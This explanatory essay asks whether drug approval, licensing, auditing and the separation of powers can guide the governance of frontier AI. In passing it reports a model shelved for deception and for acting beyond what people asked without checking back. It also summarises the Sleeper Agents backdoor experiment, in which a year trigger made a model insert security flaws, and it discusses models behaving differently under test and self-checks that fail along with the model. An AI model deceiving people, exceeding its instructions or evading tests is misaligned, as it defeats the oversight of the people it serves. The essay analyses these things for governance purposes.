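# Do licensing, auditing, drug approval and the separation of powers offer sound precedents for governing AI?

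## Four institutions and how an argument from precedent works

People who propose ways to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often start from an existing institution. Four that recur are the approval of new drugs, the licensing of professions such as medicine, the auditing of company accounts, and the separation of powers in a constitution. Advocates treat each as a precedent, meaning a reason for governing AI in a certain way or a model of how to do it. Critics reply that AI is too new, or too unlike medicines and balance sheets, for the comparison to guide policy.

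Two decisions by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrate the dispute. In both, OpenAI set the standard and judged whether its own product met it. In early September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, although the model's hacking ability met the level that OpenAI's own safety rules label "Critical", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported. OpenAI said that it had strengthened its protections against harmful use, and it released the model in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in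 *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

On a podcast on 6 October, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, compared AI regulation to drug approval. According to *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said that nobody can develop a new drug and simply put it on sale. The maker first has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through work costing something like a billion dollars, and Hinton thought that AI should face at least that much scrutiny. Shibu (2026), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, asked what a model would have to do to be approved. Others don't want an approval requirement. At a technology conference in San Francisco that autumn, founders and investors welcomed President Trump's call for the industry to police itself, as KQED's *AI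 Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported.

### The four institutions

In drug approval, a public agency such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency judges a company's product before the company may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step. The firm tests a new molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, while Phases II and III examine safety and efficacy in people who have it. The firm submits the results with manufacturing data, and the agency can refuse approval. A good theory of why the drug should work cannot replace the trials. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) makes this point about drugs designed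 with AI, where a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that patients will benefit. After approval, the agency can still demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

According to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026), taking a drug through every stage of clinical trials takes about a decade and costs more than $1 billion on average, and about 90% of drugs never get that far. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments, and little from the agency's decision. They add that the regulator has influence even over profitable firms, because drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones and will need the agency's goodwill for their next application.

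A professional licence is granted to a person. Before a doctor, lawyer or engineer may practise, an outside board or professional body checks the applicant's education and examination results, and often a period of supervised work. That body can later investigate complaints and suspend or withdraw the licence, which stops the holder from practising. People debating AI use the word more loosely. Carpenter and Ezell list proposals for licences to develop a model, deploy one or run a large data centre, and the holder of such a licence would normally be a company.

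Financial auditors check a company's accounts after the period they cover, usually a year. An outside accounting firm compares the accounts with accounting standards by examining records, testing samples of transactions and asking banks and customers to confirm what the company has recorded. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. The auditor cannot stop the company from trading, but a bad opinion can lead investors to sell, lenders to ask for their money back, and regulators or courts to punish whoever falsified the figures. Because the company pays the auditor's fee, the auditor's independence is a constant concern. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 imposed stricter rules after earlier arrangements had failed (Sawaf, 2026, *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*).

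The separation of powers restrains the state. A legislature makes general rules, an executive carries them out, and courts decide whether a particular person's conduct falls under them. Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, describes this as an orderly sequence. Before officials use the state's force against someone, the legislature must have made a rule that applies to everybody, and a court must have found, in a proper proceeding, that the rule covers that person's conduct.

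Waldron distinguishes this principle from two others that often go under the same name. Division of power means that no one person or body holds too much power, whatever the functions involved. Checks and balances let one body block another, as a president does by vetoing a bill or a court by striking down a statute. James Madison, whom Waldron quotes, called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". The distinctions matter for AI because a proposal to "separate powers" inside a company, or between companies and the state, could mean any of the three. A plan to have one team write the safety rules and another apply them separates functions, but it creates no check unless someone can also block a decision.

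The four institutions differ so much in when they act and how much power they have that a call to regulate AI "like other serious industries" settles very little. For example, a drug agency can keep a product off the market, while an auditor can only report.

### Frontier AI and who tests it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Developers are the companies that train the models. Deployers put the models to use, as when a bank runs its customer service on a model it did not train. Carpenter and Ezell give four usual traits of frontier systems: they serve many purposes, they cost a great deal to develop, people can use their abilities for harm as well as good, and some of their risks arise across a whole society or economy rather than in a single use. OpenAI's description of Astra, which Ray quotes, covers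 uses as varied as web browsing, professional work, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. Some of these abilities can help or harm, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them.

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Before GPT-6 Astra was used even inside the company, OpenAI ran an evaluation of its alignment (whether it does what people intend), with the power to block that use. Staff and outsiders also tried to break the model's safeguards with crafted requests, which is known as jailbreaking. OpenAI described its tests and findings in a public document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days later, it added to the limitations section that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A drug regulator could say something similar about any clinical trial, but OpenAI was deciding for itself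 how much of that doubt to accept.

Developers also largely write the rules that turn test results into decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit the company to certain responses when a model crosses one. As Sawaf points out, the company sets the thresholds, runs the evaluations and decides whether to deploy.

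Governments play an uneven part in this. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests some models by agreement with their developers. The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment before certain high-risk uses. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results to the government but gave it no veto, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The American executive has since shown that it can still intervene. In July 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, described an episode in which export controls took Anthropic and the rest of the industry by surprise. It complained that companies had no clear public standard for what makes a model "safe" or "dangerous", and no way of knowing what the executive could do to a model it thought too dangerous to release. Developers' freedom to decide for themselves therefore has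 limits that are hard to predict.

### The parts of an argument from precedent

In a court of law, a precedent can bind later judges. An institution offered as a precedent for AI binds nobody. It persuades by analogy, and an analogy has parts that one can examine separately. Hinton's argument, written out in full, would run roughly like this:

1. The source case is drug approval, where a company may not sell its product until a public agency has judged the tests.
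2. The target case is a developer about to release a frontier model.
3. The two cases share certain features. Both products can seriously harm people who have no means of examining them, and both companies make money by releasing and lose it by waiting.
4. The conclusion carries over: a developer should not release its model until a public agency has judged the tests.

People often leave the third step unstated, and much of the disagreement is about it. Any two things have something in common, so a long list of similarities proves little by itself. Similarities and differences matter when they bear on why the source institution exists or why it works. The fact that a drug is a chemical and a model is software does not by itself tell us whether the seller should be the one to vouch for the product. It matters more if the regulator cannot say exactly what it is approving, because approval regulation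 depends on having a definite product to examine. Carpenter and Ezell complain that the debate has relied on "vague metaphors" when it needed a condition-by-condition comparison.

Hinton's words "at least" imply a further premise, that AI is no less dangerous than a new drug, so a rule strict enough for drugs is the minimum for AI. His reasons were that people already use AI to improve AI and that its abilities are growing exponentially. He guessed that things might be much worse within a year or two, and called this speculation. Someone could accept the analogy with drugs but doubt his view of the danger, or share his alarm but think that drug approval is the wrong response.

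### Principle, mechanism and results

"AI should have an FDA" can express at least three claims, and speakers often run them together.

The first is a claim about principle, that the reason for the older institution also applies to AI. On this view, a company that profits from a product should not be the final judge of its safety, whether the product is a pill or a model. To dispute this, a critic would have to show that AI companies have no such conflict of interest, or that something else, such as the fear of lawsuits, already keeps it in check.

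A claim about mechanism goes further. On this claim, the same arrangement of tests, dossier and veto would work if a government set it up for AI. It would work only if somebody could define the product, find the firms that make it and measure the risks. Carpenter and Ezell discuss almost nothing but this claim, and they say explicitly that they make no judgment on whether approval regulation is optimal or efficient, even for medicines.

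The third claim, about results, is that AI would become safer, or the public's trust in it better founded, to roughly the degree that people credit to drug regulation. This needs evidence on how well the institution works in its original field and reasons to expect it to work as well elsewhere. The Cato Institute disputes this claim. It calls FDA-style pre-approval "deeply flawed" and especially unsuitable for a fast-moving technology, an objection that even a perfect copy of the FDA would not answer.

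Outside auditing shows how separate the claims in an argument from precedent can be. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed later the same month, also makes room for outside auditors. A pension fund manager who relies on audited accounts every working day might now consider outside audits for AI companies.

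The manager may readily accept the principle that somebody else should check developers' safety claims, since developers gain from a favourable report. But the manager could still reject auditing as the mechanism. Auditors compare a company's accounts with written standards and test them against outside evidence, such as bank statements and customers' records. AI has no settled public standard of safety, and no outside record shows what a model will do next month. Auditors also look at the books only once a quarter or once a year. Even Sawaf, who sees auditing and the other precedents as instances of a single principle, thinks that is too slow for systems that act at machine speed.

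Even with good standards in place and auditors free to examine whatever they needed, the manager might still reject the claim about results. Audited companies have collapsed in fraud, and the United States tightened its rules in 2002 because auditing had failed. A company can restate false accounts, and investors can sue to recover some of their losses. But if an auditor wrongly passes a model that then helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, correcting the report does little to help the patients. The manager could hold these doubts and still consistently favour government inspectors with permanent access to the companies, or a ban on certain uses until better tests exist, rather than leaving the checking to developers.

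## The view that the precedents all rest on one rule

The fund manager in that example accepts that someone other than the developer should check a model's safety, but doubts everything beyond that. Sawaf, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the manager has already conceded the main point. He argues that courts, auditors, bank supervisors, drug regulators and licensing bodies all follow the rule that whoever judges an activity must be separate from whoever carries it out. AI companies break this rule, and he thinks the novelty of their technology does not excuse them. The argument is ambitious because, if it works, the precedents apply to AI whether or not a model resembles a drug or a balance sheet.

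### From the meaning of "govern" to five institutions

Sawaf argues from the meaning of the word "govern". He defines it as exercising authority, oversight and accountability, and holds that nobody can do this to themselves. Some activities can be done to oneself, and a selfie is still a photograph. But Sawaf groups governing with refereeing and licensing, whose purpose is to get a judgment from somebody else. On his account, a football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing at all. Similarly, a developer that judges its own models may be managing risk very well, but he would not call that governance.

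A definition alone can't justify this conclusion. If OpenAI renamed its Preparedness Framework a "risk-management policy", it would concede the point about language but could still release exactly the same models. The refereeing example is also less clear than it looks, because players of ultimate frisbee call their own fouls, even at world championships. This works because the opposing team is on the field and can contest any call. The people a model might harm are not in the developer's release meeting to contest its decisions. Their absence seems a better reason for wanting outside judges than the meaning of a word.

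Sawaf also argues from history, claiming that every serious institutional tradition of the last three centuries has sooner or later refused to let people judge themselves. He cites drug approval, licensing, auditing and the separation of powers, as well as bank supervision, where banks do not decide for themselves whether they hold enough capital.

Sawaf uses this rule to answer the objection, which he states fairly, that AI is not a court, a clinical trial or a balance sheet and differs in kind from anything these traditions dealt with. He replies that the institutions are "five instances of the same principle" and that AI is another, so he isn't drawing an analogy. The distinction matters because each relevant difference between a model and a drug weakens an argument by analogy but not an argument from a general rule. Someone who learned from cases about horses that theft is wrong doesn't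 need a new comparison when people start stealing cars. A critic therefore has to show that the rule is false or that AI is an exception.

AI's novelty still matters a great deal to how the rule could be applied, even if it may not affect whether the rule applies. Sawaf finds the older institutions too slow for AI, so he proposes a layer of software outside the developer's control that checks everything passing between a model and its users. By his own standard, an exact copy of the FDA would fail.

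### No one may judge their own case

The rule is much older than three centuries. Lawyers call it *nemo iudex in sua causa* ("no one should be judge in their own case"), and the Roman emperor Justinian's law code contains a provision with almost that title. According to *Iudex in propria causa* (Yale, 1974), the earliest writers on English law already understood that a judgment takes three separate persons: a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons for the rule: people presumably act for their own benefit, and even if one party could judge fairly, the other would have an equal claim to the job. He also wrote that a judge who stands to gain from one side's victory has taken "an unavoidable bribe".

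The leading English case, Bonham's Case of 1610, concerned professional licensing. A college of physicians could legally fine or imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and it apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that this made the college's officers "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. Sawaf lists licensing among the institutions that learned the rule, but in the rule's most famous case it was a licensing body that broke it.

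Vermeule (2012) makes the most serious reply to the maxim in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calling it a "misleading half-truth" because public law departs from it all the time. In many American states, legislators draw their own electoral districts. Federal judges hear cases about judges' pay. Supreme Court justices each decide whether they are too biased to sit in a case, and nobody can review the decision. Many agencies write rules, prosecute people for breaking them and then decide the cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, is an example close to Sawaf's. The SEC's *Independence of certifying accountants* (1958) explained that the agency wrote the rule on auditors' independence and also held the hearings at which it could bar accountants from practising before it.

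Vermeule thinks there are often good reasons for such arrangements. Sometimes no impartial judge exists. Waldron, whom he quotes, observes that unless appeals go on forever, some institution must have the last word, and it will then be ruling on whether its own view is acceptable. In other cases an impartial judge would cost too much, know too little, threaten an institution's independence or act too slowly. So for Vermeule, showing that an arrangement breaks the maxim is never enough. One must also ask whether anyone could avoid the conflict, and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

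Both questions raise problems for AI governance. A government that wants its own country's developers to win, or that buys their models for its army, isn't a neutral judge. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. There may be other ways to limit self-dealing. The framers of the US Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members, but required a two-thirds vote. They let presidents pardon traitors, who might be their accomplices, partly because Congress could still remove the president. A comparable rule for AI might let the developer decide whether to release a model but make it pay heavily for any harm, or require both the chief executive and the head of safety to approve the release.

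Sawaf could reasonably reply that although someone always makes the final decision, some final judges have much more at stake than others. An official who wrongly approves a model does not collect the revenue from it. Vermeule's examples are also nearly all public bodies, which voters or other branches of government can restrain. He shows that the maxim cannot settle an argument alone, but not that a company should be the final judge of a product it sells.

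### When the checker fails along with the model

Another of Sawaf's arguments would apply even if nobody had a financial interest. He says that even an AI system that checked all its own outputs against written principles and caught every harmful one could not confirm that its checking was sound, because the checker and the thing it checks are the same system. If the system drifts, its judgment drifts too. He has in mind methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model on the model's own verdicts about whether its answers fit a list of principles. He thinks self-evaluation is reliable only when the evaluator is plainly independent of what it measures, as a thermostat is of the room, or when the two fail for unrelated reasons.

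Suppose, as an invented example, that a model does something harmful in 1% of its tasks, and that a checker misses one harmful act in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the harm, undetected harm occurs in 0.1% of tasks. If the flaw that causes the harm also makes the checker miss it every time, the figure is 1%, and the checker reports no problems. Most real cases probably lie between these two. Sawaf himself accepts that Constitutional AI measurably reduces harmful outputs for the kinds of request that the training covered.

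The argument is strong against letting a model be its own only examiner, but much weaker against letting a company examine its own model. Sawaf tends to treat the two as one. He describes current oversight as running on the same computing substrate as the model and under the same organisation's authority, but these are separate problems with different remedies. OpenAI's staff don't drift when a model drifts, and the company's own head of safety systems described the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra. But the staff do share an employer with the people who built the model, and that employer makes money from releases.

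A company can reduce shared errors without an outsider by having people or a quite different model do the checking. An outside agency that used a copy of the company's model as its examiner could miss all the same errors as the model, even if the agency were fully independent in law.

### Capability and legitimacy

Sawaf argues that an outside judge is needed even if OpenAI's own staff can find a serious fault and the company then withholds the model. He distinguishes capability, which is what a mechanism can do, from legitimacy, which, as he uses the word, depends on whether others can independently verify claims about what it did. An audit by someone on the company's payroll isn't independent, however good it is.

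Sawaf also describes how OpenAI went ahead with a plan to allow adult content for age-verified users after safety staff raised the alarm. He relies on a single newspaper report, so he presents the case as an illustration rather than evidence. Outsiders cannot tell whether this case or the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more typical of OpenAI, because they see only what the company discloses or what leaks. This is a drawback of letting a company judge itself, even if its internal decisions are mostly good.

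Financial regulators have long reasoned similarly. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule from November 2000, has two goals, to make audits unbiased and to give investors confidence that they are. The SEC separated these goals because outsiders can rarely observe an auditor's objectivity directly. Under the rule, an auditor counts as independent only if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think so.

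However, Sawaf uses a weaker notion of legitimacy than political theorists, who usually mean a right to make decisions that bind other people. A university laboratory that reproduced all of OpenAI's tests could verify the company's claims but would still have no right to stop a release. Examiners also need capability, because an independent examiner who cannot understand a model cannot verify claims about it. Sawaf agrees that serious oversight requires access to the inside of the model, and he believes that outsiders can have this access without giving up their independence. He may be right, but his paper includes no trial of the design it proposes, so Vermeule's trade-off between impartiality and expertise still applies.

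### How much self-judgment the precedents contain

The five institutions also follow the rule less strictly than Sawaf's summary suggests. Under the international Basel rules, large banks may use their own risk models to calculate part of their capital requirement, once supervisors have approved the models. Many licensing boards consist largely of members of the profession, so doctors license other doctors.

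This mixture supports a narrower rule than Sawaf's. A drug company runs its own trials but cannot approve the drug, and an audited company pays for the audit opinion but cannot sign it. In both cases the party being examined does much of the work, but someone else makes the final decision. Frontier AI does not meet even this narrower rule, since OpenAI alone decided whether to release Astra.

The mixture counts against Sawaf's stronger claim, that any arrangement depending on the developer's cooperation is disguised self-governance. He faults the EU's AI Act because it reaches AI systems only through what developers report. The FDA would also fail by that standard, because it depends on trials that manufacturers run. His best reply is that a manufacturer who stops cooperating with the FDA cannot sell the drug. That is true, but a legislature could give an AI regulator the same leverage. Relying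 on developers' reports would then be a weakness to manage, much as it is for medicines.

He also gets the history of auditing wrong. He writes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put into law the principle that auditors cannot be employees of the firm they audit, because earlier arrangements had failed "in exactly the way" that AI self-governance does. The principle was decades old by then. The Securities Act of 1933 required a company registering securities to file accounts certified by an "independent public or certified accountant", and that requirement still stands in the U.S. Code's *Schedule of information required in registration statement*. By 1958 the SEC's rule excluded any accountant who was a director, officer or employee of the client or had a direct financial interest in it. The agency even ruled against a firm that held the only key to a client's safe deposit box, because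 the firm was in effect auditing its own work.

Sarbanes-Oxley tightened these rules. According to the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, the changes included further limits on selling other services to audit clients, advance approval of the auditor's services by the client's audit committee, rotation of senior partners, and a one-year wait before a member of the audit team could take certain management jobs at the client without disqualifying the audit firm.

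Enron, the energy company whose fall helped to bring about the Act, had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*, the firm cared more about its consulting profits than its auditing duties. The article that Sawaf cites on this point, Healy and Palepu's *The Fall of Enron* (2003), also concerns the incentives of outside intermediaries. The formal separation that Sawaf recommends was therefore already in place at Enron, and it failed because the auditor depended on the company for income.

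The oversight of auditors fits Sawaf's rule better than his own example does. The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* records that at a Senate hearing in 1933, a senator asked Arthur Carter, who spoke for New York's accountants, who audited the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience." The profession went on regulating itself until Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee it. In the PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*, the speaker said that under self-regulation the same kinds of accounting problems and poor audits had kept recurring from the 1970s into the new century. The board has an obvious interest in that account, but the record does fit the rule.

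### Accepting the rule without a mechanism

The narrower rule, that a developer should not have the last word on its own model, doesn't settle who should have it. In 1933, senators considered having government staff audit companies. Carter told them that public accountants were better equipped to do it than the average government agency, and Congress chose private auditors. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Reforms of the Auditing Profession* (2018) points out that banks, by contrast, have government examiners. Both arrangements satisfy the rule. The Senate committee had other concerns, including keeping federal agencies from vouching for the soundness of any investment.

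Sawaf does not say which bodies should run his checking layer, where their authority would come from or how countries would coordinate. He holds that these questions become answerable once people accept the need for separation. This is reasonable as philosophy, since one can know that a defendant shouldn't be the judge before anyone has designed a court, but a legislator needs more. Vermeule's test requires comparing the developer with a particular agency or audit firm that has known skills, powers and interests of its own. If every available outsider would judge worse than the developer, it might be better to break the rule and leave the decision with the developer, under heavy liability.

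The rule does change what a developer has to prove. Even if OpenAI or Anthropic has excellent safety staff, it would still have to show that any outsider who could realistically take over the decision would make worse decisions, or that lawsuits and other penalties already restrain the company about as well as an outside judge would.

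## The view that AI is too different for the precedents to guide

Sawaf's rule would take the release decision away from OpenAI, which would help only if some agency, auditor or board could learn to make that decision well. People who raise the novelty objection doubt this. Many of them agree that developers shouldn't have the last word, but they think drug agencies, auditors and licensing boards work because of facts about medicines, accounts and people that don't hold for AI. If they're right, copying those institutions would add cost and delay without making AI safer.

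### What makes AI different

Policy analyst Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. His earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave four reasons why frontier AI needs "qualitatively different" governance from that of the big technologies of the past fifty years. A model can attempt almost any mental task, anyone who has it can copy it, it gets better and cheaper very fast, and researchers don't fully understand how it works. People often add that a model may behave differently when tested, and that it can act without a person approving each step.

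The range of uses matters because an overseer has to know what to test. A drug agency approves a medicine for a named condition, so the maker can test it on patients who have that condition. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, point out in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that the engineers who build a language model cannot anticipate all its uses, let alone test for them. An examiner who finds that a model writes excellent software has learned almost nothing about the advice it gives to a suicidal teenager.

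Copying weakens remedies applied after a mistake. A carmaker recalling a faulty part knows roughly how many it sold and to whom, but a developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model from strangers' computers. Copying also lets one criminal do the work of thousands. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day, which would leave the police to pursue each case separately and give the developer little reason to prevent more.

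An examiner also can't check a model by reading its design. Engineers choose what each part of an engine does, but machine learning developers write only the training procedure, which then produces the model. The examiner has to judge the model mostly from its behaviour, and that judgement is only as good as the sample of behaviour tested. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself. But an examiner who tested the model only when it was told the year was 2023 would have passed it.

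Some AI systems also act instead of advising. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists systems that freeze bank accounts, remove posts and carry out trades, sometimes too fast for anyone to review each case. A doctor can ignore bad advice from a computer, but when a system acts directly, no person checks the decision before it takes effect.

These differences make one another more serious. An overseer could accept a product that nobody understands if tests reliably predicted what it would do, and could accept weak tests if the maker could withdraw a faulty product. But tests may not reliably predict what an open-weight frontier model will do, and its maker may be unable to withdraw it.

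### The "analogy trap"

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues at Harvard think lawmakers have already fallen into an "analogy trap" by forcing AI into familiar categories. Treating AI as a product suggests a safety check before it goes on sale. Treating it as a platform, like a social network, suggests content moderation, disclosure and users' rights to complain. Treating it as infrastructure, like nuclear plants or aviation, suggests certification, continuous monitoring and accident reports. They say the EU's AI Act shifts between all three, producing a patchwork of "overlapping, often contradictory" rules.

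They compare this with the treatment of digital currencies. American authorities class Bitcoin as property when taxing it and as a commodity when policing its trading, and they class some other digital assets as securities.

That comparison weakens their case. Rules contradict each other only if nobody can obey them all, and a Bitcoin owner can both pay the tax and follow the trading rules. A car is likewise property to the tax office, a product to the safety regulator and a source of pollution to the environment agency. The same objection applies to the contradiction they describe in AI policy, between controls on exporting advanced chips to adversaries and domestic safety rules too weak to prevent catastrophes from the same technology. A government could fix that by strengthening the domestic rules, without giving up any analogy.

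The argument about gaps in the rules is stronger. Rules that let individuals contest decisions about themselves do little about a system's effect on public debate. Rules modelled on product safety focus on the point of sale, after the developer has settled the design. If every agency's rules start with the finished product, no agency examines the choices made in training.

They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and businesses, and balancing power among the four. But they argue for this with another analogy. They note that the law came to treat corporations as actors because others already had to bargain with them and respond to their decisions, and they say the same is now true of some AI systems. They also propose familiar remedies, including oversight bodies that can compel evidence, and fiduciary duties (legal duties to put someone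 else's interests first) like those of company directors. And they concede that policymakers "often, and successfully" borrow from existing frameworks.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark make a more practical version of the novelty objection, which is that there is a "fundamental mismatch" between the tools governments have and the problem AI poses. Drug regulators can use centuries of work in statistics to predict what a medicine will do in the body, and car regulators can draw on long experience of crashes. They argue that most of the equivalent methods don't exist yet for AI, so governments would have to invent the science of testing while writing the rules.

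They call one result a technical deficit, meaning that the rules don't specify what a company's system must do. Their example of a rule that does is Canada's toy standard, under which a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame spreads 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Laws on AI call for systems that are "fair" or "robust" but include no such test. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness but lets the business define them.

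Governments hope that industry standards bodies will supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark object that this creates a democratic deficit. When the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode on riverboats, but people disagree about what counts as fair hiring, and engineers employed by the affected companies have no mandate to decide that.

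Hadfield and Clark describe a partial counterexample from China. A Chinese standard for generative AI calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. This shows that a state can write precise rules for AI, but not that the rules make models better or safer. Hadfield and Clark say the effect on quality and cost is still unknown.

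Their solution, which they first published in 2019, is a regulatory market. It would work like this:

1. A government decides what result it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle.
2. Private organisations, whether companies or charities, develop ways of achieving that result and apply for a licence to act as regulators.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. They can choose which one, and can switch.
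4. The private regulators set detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. They compete on price and convenience, but all must achieve the result that the government set.
5. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at inventing better tests, and they want the competition to attract money and talent to that work. Each country could set its own goals and license only the regulators it trusted, so the United States and China wouldn't have to agree on common standards.

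Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, one that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose work justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins.

The scheme depends on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator gets results. It can count crashes involving self-driving cars, but two years without a biological attack would be little evidence that the red-teaming was any good. The experts would have to judge the tests directly, and the lack of a mature science of testing was the original reason for doubting ordinary regulation. Competing firms might produce better tests, but the government would still need people who could tell a good test from a bad one, as Hadfield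 and Clark accept.

They also acknowledge other ways the scheme could fail. Two or three developers may be too few to support several competing regulators. They add that private regulators may go easy on the companies that pay them, citing the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which followed years of underfunded supervision by the American aviation regulator.

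### Ball's private regulators

Ball objects to precedents for a different reason. In the blog post *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), he wrote that every AI policy researcher has a favourite analogy, such as cars, nuclear weapons or books. He uses analogies himself, and worries less that they mislead than that they "constrain our imaginations". Governing is mental work, and AI does mental work, so AI's regulators will have tools that no earlier regulators had. An agency modelled on those of the twentieth century might never discover what those tools could do.

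His proposal builds on Hadfield and Clark's. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would write safety and security standards for developers and audit each developer once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. A developer that earned a certificate would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

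Ball sees the danger that developers would choose the most lenient body, and he proposes to counter it with collective punishment. If a lax body overlooks a problem at one company and a disaster follows, the commission can revoke the body's licence, and all its other clients lose their protection. Careful developers would therefore avoid a body with careless clients. But the threat becomes less believable as a body grows. If one body certified every major American developer, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, so a commission might well hesitate to do it.

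Hadfield and Clark's democratic objection also applies to the proposal. In their scheme, elected governments choose the goals and companies have to take part, whereas in Ball's, private bodies would work out what safety requires and the commission would not have broad power to make rules. Ball would accept that because he fears that a central regulator would give threatened professions, such as teachers, lawyers and doctors, a single place to lobby against AI. Private rule-making also has a long record in computing. *Private Standards-Based AI Governance* (Mueller, 2025) describes agreed technical standards as the dominant way of governing digital technologies, from the internet to encryption.

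Ball relies on precedent for the legal protection at the centre of his plan. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a telephone, and nobody sues the power company over a customer's misuse of electricity. He thinks frontier AI is likewise a foundation for other activity, and that its misuses are too varied for lawsuits to handle well. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a model, unlike a phone line, can write the fraudster's script, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also notes that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated in America, so their protection comes with duties that go well beyond a voluntary certificate.

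TBPN Digest (2026) reports that Ball expects some public oversight of frontier developers to be necessary and has more recently compared it to bank regulation, in which the state supervises the bank but does not approve each loan. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*, Ball prefers that comparison to FDA approval because a drug is a fixed product and AI keeps changing.

### From "different" to "inapplicable"

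Ball makes sensible use of AI's differences in preferring banks to drugs as a precedent. The broader objection overlooks that a difference matters only if it bears on why the older institution works, and only some of AI's differences do.

Nobody fully understands how AI models work, but that alone doesn't invalidate the comparison with drugs, because drug approval rests on trials. Researchers still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, yet it is widely sold. Unreliable tests of AI models would invalidate the comparison, because drug trials are useful only if they predict what will happen to later patients.

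Regulators have already faced a product that behaved differently under test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. European regulators later required tests on the open road. The problem is harder with AI, because a developer might not know that its model behaves differently under test, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software themselves. That is a reason for examiners to test models in realistic conditions and look inside them, rather than a reason to have no examiners.

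The same difference between AI and earlier technologies can weaken one precedent without weakening another. A model's countless uses are a serious problem for an agency that approves products one use at a time, but much less of one for the separation of powers, which was designed for governments that also do countless things. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them, because others may have copied them, but a company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off.

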